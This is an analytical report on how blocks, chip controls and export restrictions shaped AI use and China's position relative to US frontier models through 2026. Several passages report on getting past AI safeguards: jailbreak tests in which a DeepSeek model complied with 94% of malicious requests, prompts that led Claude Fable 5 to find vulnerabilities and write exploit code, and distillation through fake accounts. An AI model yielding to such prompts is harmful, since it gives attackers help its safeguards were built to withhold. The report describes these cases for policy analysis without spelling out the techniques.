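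AI use in Iran, Belarus and Russia grew faster than the world average, but so did use in neighboring countries that aren't blocked. Iran kept pace with Türkiye, and Russia with Kazakhstan. Microsoft found rapid growth across much of Asia and credits it partly to models getting better at local languages. Such improvements may have helped in Iran too, although Persian isn't among the 14 languages in the test Microsoft cites.

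Equal percentage growth from a lower base also means fewer new users. Russia added 1.9 percentage points while Kazakhstan added 3.2, so the gap between them widened from 5.1 points to 6.4.

An undercount can distort levels more than growth rates. If Microsoft counts one in three Russian AI users in every period, its level is far too low but its growth rate is right. The growth rate is wrong if the undercount changes over time, which is probably what happened in China. Microsoft estimates that China gained 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, while the world gained 1.5. If people were moving to Doubao and Yuanbao, Microsoft would measure almost no growth, however many new users those apps attracted.

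Mixing in the world average can also make a country's AI use appear to grow when it hasn't. In the earlier example, a country at 4% in a world at 16% gets an estimate of 10%, because each figure has half the weight. If the world average rises to 19% and the country stays at 4%, its estimate rises to 11.5%, an increase of 15% with no new users. Some of the estimated growth in Iran and Russia could come from this effect if few people there share their data.

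These rates show that AI use kept spreading in countries that had lacked official access for years, at roughly the same pace as in neighboring countries. They don't show what happens when a country loses access, because the blocks were already in place at the start of 2025. The blocks may reduce the number of users in Russia and Iran, but there is no sign that the relative gap is growing.

Microsoft's next report came out on September 21, 2026. According to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the share of the world's working-age population using AI reached 18.8% in the second quarter, and use rose in nearly every economy.

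### Different suppliers

Blocked countries differ most from the rest in which AI products people use. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in the second half of 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also names Iran as one of DeepSeek's strongest markets. DeepSeek's share remained small in North America and Europe, and in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives they liked.

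Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its being free, requiring no credit card, and being available where American services weren't. Not needing a credit card matters because sanctions often cut off payments as well as the service. DeepSeek use was also two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, according to Microsoft, although most African countries have no block like Russia's. Price and promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei were enough there. The absence of ChatGPT therefore can't fully explain DeepSeek's success in Belarus or Cuba, but its share of around half the market is far above what it reached in open countries of similar wealth.

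The 89% for China is almost certainly too high. If Microsoft calculated market share from the same 19 tools, it left out Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi. The figure still shows that American chatbots have very little of the Chinese market, since counting those products could only shrink their share.

In Russia, a local study by Beeline found that the domestic chatbot Alisa AI, made by Yandex and listed by Microsoft as Alice, had 67% of users in the first quarter of 2026, followed by DeepSeek with 29% and ChatGPT with 7%. These add up to more than 100% because some people use several. Microsoft's figure for DeepSeek a few months earlier was 43%. The difference is probably because Microsoft measures website use on Windows computers, while Alisa's users are mostly on phones and in Yandex's own apps, though DeepSeek may have lost share.

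The Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, using January 2026 data from the analytics companies Similarweb and Sensor Tower, describes a world AI market splitting into three. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have similar user bases in countries as different as the United States, India and Brazil, but barely any users in China or Russia. DeepSeek is the only product with a large audience in all three markets. VPNs may hide some use of the Western products in China and Russia.

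DeepSeek also seems to have brought in new users rather than only replacing other suppliers. China's usage share rose from about 8% before the company released its best-known model in January 2025 to 20% afterward, while the American share stayed at about 25%. Misra and colleagues attribute the rise to DeepSeek. Some of the apparent new users were probably switching from chatbots that Microsoft doesn't track, so the true increase was smaller than 12 points. But if even half of it was real, tens of millions of Chinese people began using AI only when a good free chatbot arrived. The blocks may therefore have reduced use until a good enough domestic product appeared.

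Russian companies also buy both domestic and Chinese models. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from Yandex AI Studio, a platform that sells businesses access to many models. The figures measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Model | Maker's country | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | Russia | 54% |
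| Alibaba's Qwen | China | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 13.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | United States | 7.5% |

Yandex's share is probably higher on its own platform than in Russia as a whole. The shares are also measured in tokens rather than customers, so a few large companies could account for much of the Chinese share. The head of the platform said the use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year.

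OpenAI, an American company, doesn't serve Russia, but Russian businesses could still use GPT-OSS because its weights are open. GPT-OSS accounted for about one in every 13 tokens they used on the platform.

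## Did being cut off slow or speed China's catch-up in AI?

China's best AI models trailed America's by 14 months in May 2024, and by three to eight months on most estimates from 2026. American companies tightened their restrictions on Chinese users during the same period, so the restrictions did not stop China from catching up. It is harder to tell whether they slowed it, because American controls on chip exports began at almost the same time and Chinese laboratories kept using American models through intermediaries. In November 2026, after American companies and the US government had closed some of those routes, at least one leading Chinese laboratory was behind schedule.

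### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on an index that combines many tests. It measures the gap on each day as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released on April 16 of that year, so the gap was about eight and a half months. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had forecast that spring that China would probably match American models within the year.

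The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares AI models using a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. Estimating difficulty separately lets CAISI compare models tested on different sets of tasks.

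CAISI (2026) applied the method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighting five subjects equally. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the best American model in the evaluation.

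| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, not public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
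| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

The mathematics scores are close to 100%, so a better model could barely score higher. Public questions can also end up in training data, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much worse on the two tests that CAISI kept from developers. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it isn't neutral.

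A gap measured in percentages is harder to interpret than one measured in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the gap at 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. But in CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 44% behind on PortBench. The average gap across many tests will therefore shrink as the tests become easy, even if the leader keeps its advantage on hard work.

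Estimates of China's lag can differ by months even for a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, Kimi K3 won 30 against Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, but only 12 against Fable 5. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, put the model at least four months behind and probably six.

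Government testers found a wide gap in cyber capabilities between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the best American models took full control of the target program 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

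The gap in cybersecurity has been closing, though. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. It cited an American AI developer's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American maker had considered it too dangerous for general release.

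| Date | Comparison | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI's index | 14 months |
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI's index | About 8.5 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 months |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks, by UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Zhipu's newest model, on building exploits | About 5 months |
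| December 3, 2026 | Best open-weight model, on Raschka's index | 93 days |

Some rows cover open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, but this makes little difference because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The rows use different tests, so the fall in the lag from 14 months to three exaggerates the progress. Epoch AI's tally of open-weight models shows an average lag of four months since January, which supports a smaller fall.

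### Routes around the blocks

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and corresponds roughly to r in the leader-and-follower model. The American part corresponds to k. It includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, returning staff, espionage, and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their own work.

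Published papers were the easiest way for AI methods to reach China. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Leading American laboratories now keep most of their methods secret, so China probably learns less from papers than it used to.

American open weights have also become less useful to China. In Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 in January 2025, while Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, scored 133. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models, so open weights now go mostly from China to the United States.

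Returning staff may matter more than either. An engineer who has worked on a frontier model knows which ideas worked and which failed, and companies rarely publish their failures. But tilmanr and Schaeffer don't estimate the effect of returning staff, and it would be hard to measure. The closest evidence is that Chinese economists with co-authors abroad lost less than others when Google left China.

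The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms sell some of the data that Chinese companies use to train their models. These sales don't depend on access to a chatbot or an API.

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation has caused the most argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of it, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 policy essay that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. By September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. The House Homeland Security Committee says the methods included fraudulent accounts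 and networks of intermediaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and they would benefit if governments helped keep rivals out. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and objects to the American description of it as theft. Both descriptions can be accurate, because developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but using fake accounts to collect a competitor's answers breaks the competitor's terms.

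Researchers outside the companies mostly think distillation has helped Chinese laboratories but doesn't fully explain their progress. Just Security reports a view from the Brookings Institution that it may partly explain how these laboratories get close to the frontier with far less computing power. Analysts cited by Osmonbekov also credit more efficient methods. Anthropic has acknowledged, as IAPS notes, that large-scale distillation still requires a lot of computing power, so it can't fully replace chips.

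The cybersecurity comparison is a reason to doubt the stronger claims. Zhipu could hardly have collected answers in bulk from Mythos Preview, because the public never had access to it, yet Zhipu reached a similar level in about five months. It may have learned from other American models that were on sale, but it still had to get from their level to that of Mythos Preview, presumably through its own work.

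The best evidence of how much distillation contributes is what happened when it became harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but hadn't done so by November 26. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, citing a person familiar with the matter. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is much smaller than GLM-5.5's roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the smaller model perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

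So distillation was probably useful to Z.ai, since blocking it delayed the company's most important product. How useful is unclear, because the source is anonymous and said only that the block was "partly" responsible for the delay.

### When American suppliers left

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025. In July 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba imposed its own restriction, banning its staff from using Claude Code.

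OpenAI's exit is unlikely to have had a large effect on the best Chinese laboratories. Serious harm should have widened the gap over the next year or so, but the gap was smaller at the end of 2025 than in May 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 only six months after the block began. This is weak evidence that the exit was harmless, because R1 drew on years of earlier work and many other things changed.

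Alibaba's ban suggests one reason. Some of the company's programmers were probably still using Claude Code ten months after Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned firms, since Alibaba would have had little need to ban a tool that nobody used. The ban presumably moved some of them to domestic tools, as Alibaba develops its own Qwen models. Judging by Hua's findings on the loss of Fable 5, they would have lost little by switching to a model a few months older.

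The exits could still have helped Chinese companies by sending them customers, but the available figures show little evidence of this. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China rose with DeepSeek's R1, not with OpenAI's departure six months earlier. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its current subscription and usage income projected over a year, grew from about $200 million in April 2026 to about $300 million in June. But none of the three restrictions fell within those months, and some of that income probably came from customers abroad.

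The customers are even less likely to have paid for the research. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they cover with subsidized computing and money from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, but it can draw on its large e-commerce and cloud businesses. Brookings adds that Chinese startups are short of capital as well as chips, which suggests that the departing American companies did not leave them a rich market.

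A protected market might help indirectly, though, because investors may be more willing to cover a company's losses if its strongest competitors can't legally sell in its home market. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and the price investors pay will depend partly on how much of the Chinese market they expect it to win. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of this effect.

### Chip controls

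The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China has therefore never had free access to the best chips or the best American chatbots, and any slowdown could come from either restriction.

China has far less computing power than the United States, with about 14% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity compared with about 74%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, describes one of China's biggest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, whose Huawei chips match the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a comparison Epoch AI published the same day. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the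 equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

Huawei can't make up the difference soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, rising to nine times by 2028. Multiplying these ratios implies that Huawei will produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Much of China's capacity therefore has to come from Western chips that are bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad.

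Chinese laboratories also find domestic chips hard to train on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed training of one DeepSeek model. However, the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

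Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing helps separate the effect of the chip shortage from the effect of a shortage of knowledge. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
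| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about five points higher than OpenAI's open-weight model with almost the same amount of computing. GPT-5 scored five points higher than Qwen3, but probably used about 14 times as much computing. Chinese engineers seem to have got at least as much out of each unit of computing as American engineers, so the gap probably has more to do with chips than with methods they failed to learn because they were cut off from American services.

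This comparison has several problems. The margins of error for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS overlap slightly. OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 on American models' answers, Qwen3's score would partly reflect computing that someone else had paid for. The table also can't show whether Chinese engineers would have done better still with free access to American tools.

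French companies have access to both American chips and American models, but France's Mistral scored 135 with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek-R1 had reached four months earlier. Open access evidently isn't enough for a country to catch up, and China's laboratories had enough talent and money to do better without it.

### November 2026

Chip controls and network restrictions began to overlap on November 19, 2026, with a new Commerce Department rule. It uses license requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centers with advanced American chips. The companies use these chips over a network without importing them. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that one such operation, in the Malaysian state of Johor, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

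Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its November date partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the company then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The new chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By these estimates, the chip rule may delay the model at least as much as the safeguards did, but both come from one anonymous person.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. This would increase the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If a model is L months behind at release and the next one follows T months later, the lag grows from L to L + T in between, for an average of L + T/2. If L is two months, doubling T from six to 12 raises the average lag from five months to eight and the peak from eight to 14. Other Chinese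 companies would release models in between, so China's overall lag would rise by less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

### Faster, slower or no different?

The restrictions may have sped China up by forcing it to rely on itself. SemiAnalysis draws a parallel with the 2010s, when China's firewall kept out Google and fostered a domestic industry. Luong also connects American chip controls with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment. The narrowing gap, the efficiency of models like Qwen3 and China's lead over France fit this explanation. But Chinese laboratories have not become self-reliant, since losing access to chips and to answers from American models is delaying their flagships. There is also no sign that they funded their research with revenue from customers the Americans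 had left behind.

Another reading is that the restrictions slowed China but extra effort hid the loss. In the leader-and-follower model, a lower k and a higher r can leave the lag unchanged, so a shrinking gap doesn't rule this out. The chip evidence fits this reading best. Chinese laboratories got strong results from little computing power, and Huawei's chips and the new American rule both caused delays or threatened to. A similar loss from the blocks on chatbots and APIs is much harder to find, at least before the autumn of 2026.

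The remaining possibility is that the blocks on services hardly mattered. The gap didn't widen after OpenAI's exit, Alibaba's programmers apparently kept using Claude Code, and laboratories that wanted answers from American models found ways to collect them. For model developers, this seems the most likely reading up to mid-2026, though ordinary Chinese companies may well have lost more.

The delays at Z.ai suggest that this is changing as suppliers get better at enforcing their rules. If the safeguards matter as much as Anthropic believes, the laboratories that relied most on distillation should fall behind even if they have enough chips. If chips matter more, the companies that rented the most computing abroad should fall furthest behind, whether or not they distilled American models. Releases in the first half of 2027 should make it easier to tell which matters more.

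## Do open weights carry capability past the blocks?

DeepSeek is the clearest test of whether open weights carry capability past government blocks. At least six governments restricted its app in 2025, but anyone could download the model itself, and American and European companies sold access to it from their own servers. So open weights can get capability past app bans, though usually some months behind the frontier and only to people who have the hardware or can rent it. There is much less evidence that the bans pushed Chinese companies to publish weights.

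### What the DeepSeek bans covered

Most of the governments that acted against DeepSeek were worried about data. According to its privacy policy, the company stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, as Insurance Journal (2026) notes in a list of government measures. The table adds the American measures to that list.

| Government | Date | Who or what the measure covered |
|---|---|---|
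| Italy | January 2025 | The app, for everyone |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Government departments |
| Australia | February 2025 | Government devices |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app, for everyone |
| US states, including New York, Texas and Virginia | From early 2025 | State-owned devices |
| Germany | June 2025 | The app stores, which a regulator asked to remove the app |
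| Czech Republic | July 2025 | All DeepSeek services, in public administration |
| Netherlands | July 2025 | The app, for civil servants |
| United States | July 2026 | All DeepSeek products, and other companies' products built with them, in federal civilian agencies |

Only Italy and South Korea restricted ordinary people, and South Korea left the app on phones that already had it.

Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its cloud service the same week Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Amazon followed a day later. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, offered R1 from data centers in Europe. A company in Milan could therefore use R1 without sending anything to China.

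Microsoft was selling access to R1 when its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company didn't let its employees use the DeepSeek app. The two policies were consistent because the app sends data to China and Microsoft's copy of the model doesn't. Hosted copies weren't a way of evading the bans, since they gave people the model without sending their data to China, which most of the bans were meant to prevent.

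The American order of July 2026 goes further by covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the government notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems, though the Pentagon had already blocked its staff from the chatbot in January 2025.

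The Department of Homeland Security, which issued the order, objects partly to DeepSeek's servers being in China, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). That objection does not apply to a copy of a DeepSeek model running in Virginia. The department also cited a risk of malware, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, and that risk could apply to software built on DeepSeek's models wherever it runs.

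Enforcing the order will be hard. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking the third-party products a major challenge and notes that the order doesn't affect private computers or personal use. DeepSeek also trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers and published it as a separate model, which people had downloaded 4.6 million times by May 2026. A software company might build on that model and consider it American, and an agency buying the software might never learn that DeepSeek helped make the model.

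### How much do people use the weights?

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and added data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. It also counted derivatives, which are new models made by adapting a published one. Hugging Face (2026) publishes its own totals, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the models researchers had used.

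| Measure | Chinese models' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | The language models that Lambert and Brand track |
| Downloads, year to March 2026 | 41% | All models on Hugging Face |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | Derivatives of the tracked models |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | The ten most used open models |
| Papers that used one family of models, first half of 2026 | About 27% | All such papers, including those that used closed models |

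The last row is the only one that counts closed models, and it has the lowest share. OpenAI's GPT models still appeared in 44% of those papers. The other rows show that Chinese companies lead among open models, but not how much of the world's AI use runs on them.

Download counts are the least reliable of these measures. Lambert and Brand point out that every request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals. A cloud company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run but far less capable than frontier models.

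Reported download counts for Alibaba's Qwen models conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in August that they had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, gives 3 billion as the total since the models first came out, including downloads from Chinese sites. Hugging Face's count for 2026 was about 2 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, so Qwen leads by a wide margin whichever report is right.

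Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. These counts measure how often people built on Qwen, but not whether anyone used the results. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

OpenRouter's figures measure actual use, but mostly by developers who like to switch between models. A model by the Chinese phone company Xiaomi went from nothing to 27% of open-model tokens there within about a month of its release. The figures also don't separate requests that DeepSeek served itself from those that other hosts served, so they can't show how much of DeepSeek's traffic got past a ban because its weights were open.

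Dunivin's study is the best evidence on who uses these models. After adjusting for field and date, it found that scientists chose Chinese open models in 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions and 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, they chose open models from other countries in 18.5% of papers. So Chinese weights reach scientists abroad, who choose them about a quarter as often as scientists in China do. The lack of official access to ChatGPT in China may explain some of the difference, but so may language, price and what colleagues use.

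DeepSeek's large market shares in Russia, Belarus and Cuba reflect its free chatbot rather than its weights. The use of OpenAI's GPT-OSS in Russia is a better example of weights crossing a border.

### What limits this route?

Like Kimi K3, DeepSeek-R1 is too large for most users to run. At one byte each, its 671 billion parameters would require nine Nvidia H100 chips just to store. According to Hugging Face, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about 1/1,650 as many as R1.

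A company in Milan can rent cloud servers to run an open-weight model, but renting doesn't work for one in Tehran, because Microsoft and Amazon can't sell cloud services freely in Iran, whoever made the model. An American host can therefore offer a Chinese model in Italy despite an Italian ban, but it can't help a country the United States is trying to isolate. That country needs its own chips or a host in a country willing to serve it.

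Users also depend on the maker for the next model. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training code and data to themselves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a recipient can adapt the model but can't repeat the training that produced it. In the leader-and-follower model, open weights therefore help a country's users more than its AI laboratories, although laboratories can still learn a good deal by studying the weights and distilling from them.

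A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Open models are already about three months behind closed ones, and *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a new open model setting off talk of a closing gap every four to six months. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. If developers stopped publishing weights, everyone who relied on them would keep the models they had but fall another month behind the frontier every month.

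One company's withdrawal matters less if others keep publishing open models. Meta's Llama models handled 37% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. After Llama 4 disappointed that spring, Chinese models replaced them, and by August no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. The Chinese companies, which by then supplied most of the traffic, would be harder to replace, and China's draft export controls could limit their largest releases.

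Hosting a model elsewhere protects users' data but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Taiwan objected both to censorship in DeepSeek and to data ending up in China, and a copy on a server in Taipei would fix only the second problem. The American search company Perplexity had to retrain DeepSeek's R1 before its version would discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. This shows that the censorship was in the weights and that a skilled company can remove at least some of it.

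Security weaknesses spread the same way. In 2025 CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. A slight bias in the choice of questions could not explain a gap that large. A host can add filters around such a model, but customers have to trust that it did.

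### Did the bans encourage companies to publish weights?

Restrictions abroad may have sped up the spread of AI by pushing Chinese companies to release models that anyone can download. A German bank that won't send its files to China won't buy access to a closed Chinese model, however good it is, but it might run the same model on a German server if the weights were public. A Chinese company that foreigners distrust therefore loses few foreign sales by publishing its weights, and it gains users and a reputation it couldn't otherwise get.

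Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 that December, both as open weights, before any government had restricted DeepSeek's app. Those restrictions therefore can't have prompted the releases. But after India banned TikTok in 2020, Chinese companies could have expected their AI to meet distrust too.

The companies give other reasons for publishing their models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, defended closed models in 2024, but told investors in February 2025 that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that publishing the best models helps people adopt them. Neither mentioned distrust abroad, though executives may not want to draw attention to it.

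Baidu is the best test of the argument. It faced the same foreign distrust in 2024 as in 2025, but Hugging Face counts no Baidu releases on its site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. MiniMax, another Chinese company, also moved from closed to open models, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. Hugging Face dates the change to the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Competition at home explains the change better than restriction abroad, because only the competition changed between the two years.

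Companies that faced no blocks also published weights. Meta did so with Llama, and Mistral with its early models, which led the open-weight field in 2023. Like the Chinese companies, both were behind OpenAI. A company that is behind has little it can sell at a high price, but it can win users by giving its model away.

The chip shortage, which Luong also links to China's open development, may explain that openness better than the app bans do. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish its weights and let foreign hosts run the model on their own chips. But Meta had plenty of chips and published its weights anyway, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation either.

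Publishing weights did speed up the spread of capability among producers. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, as saying that some Chinese laboratories started building models only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert also says many Chinese companies came close to the best open models in about six months. These laboratories are all in China, though, so weights didn't have to cross a border to reach them.

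Distrust may have had a clearer effect on American companies. Hugging Face reports that Western organizations want commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models, and that this demand has made open releases from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, more urgent. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the demand seems real. Six months after its release, the larger GPT-OSS model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of its size had at the same age.

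## What happens when the countries that make the models withhold them?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two American AI models for 18 days, and in October China drafted export controls on its own AI. Most users had to wait only two or three weeks for a new model because of the American measures. European politicians called for homegrown AI and several large companies booked European computing power, but no European lab has reached the frontier since. China's draft could matter more to countries without strong models of their own, because it covers models that foreigners can run themselves.

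### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

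The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on June 12. It required a license for access to either model by any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that all eight other models it tested could do the exploit task, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability that a Chinese company already offered them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government did not publish its evidence at the time. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had attacked as a "Radical Left AI company".

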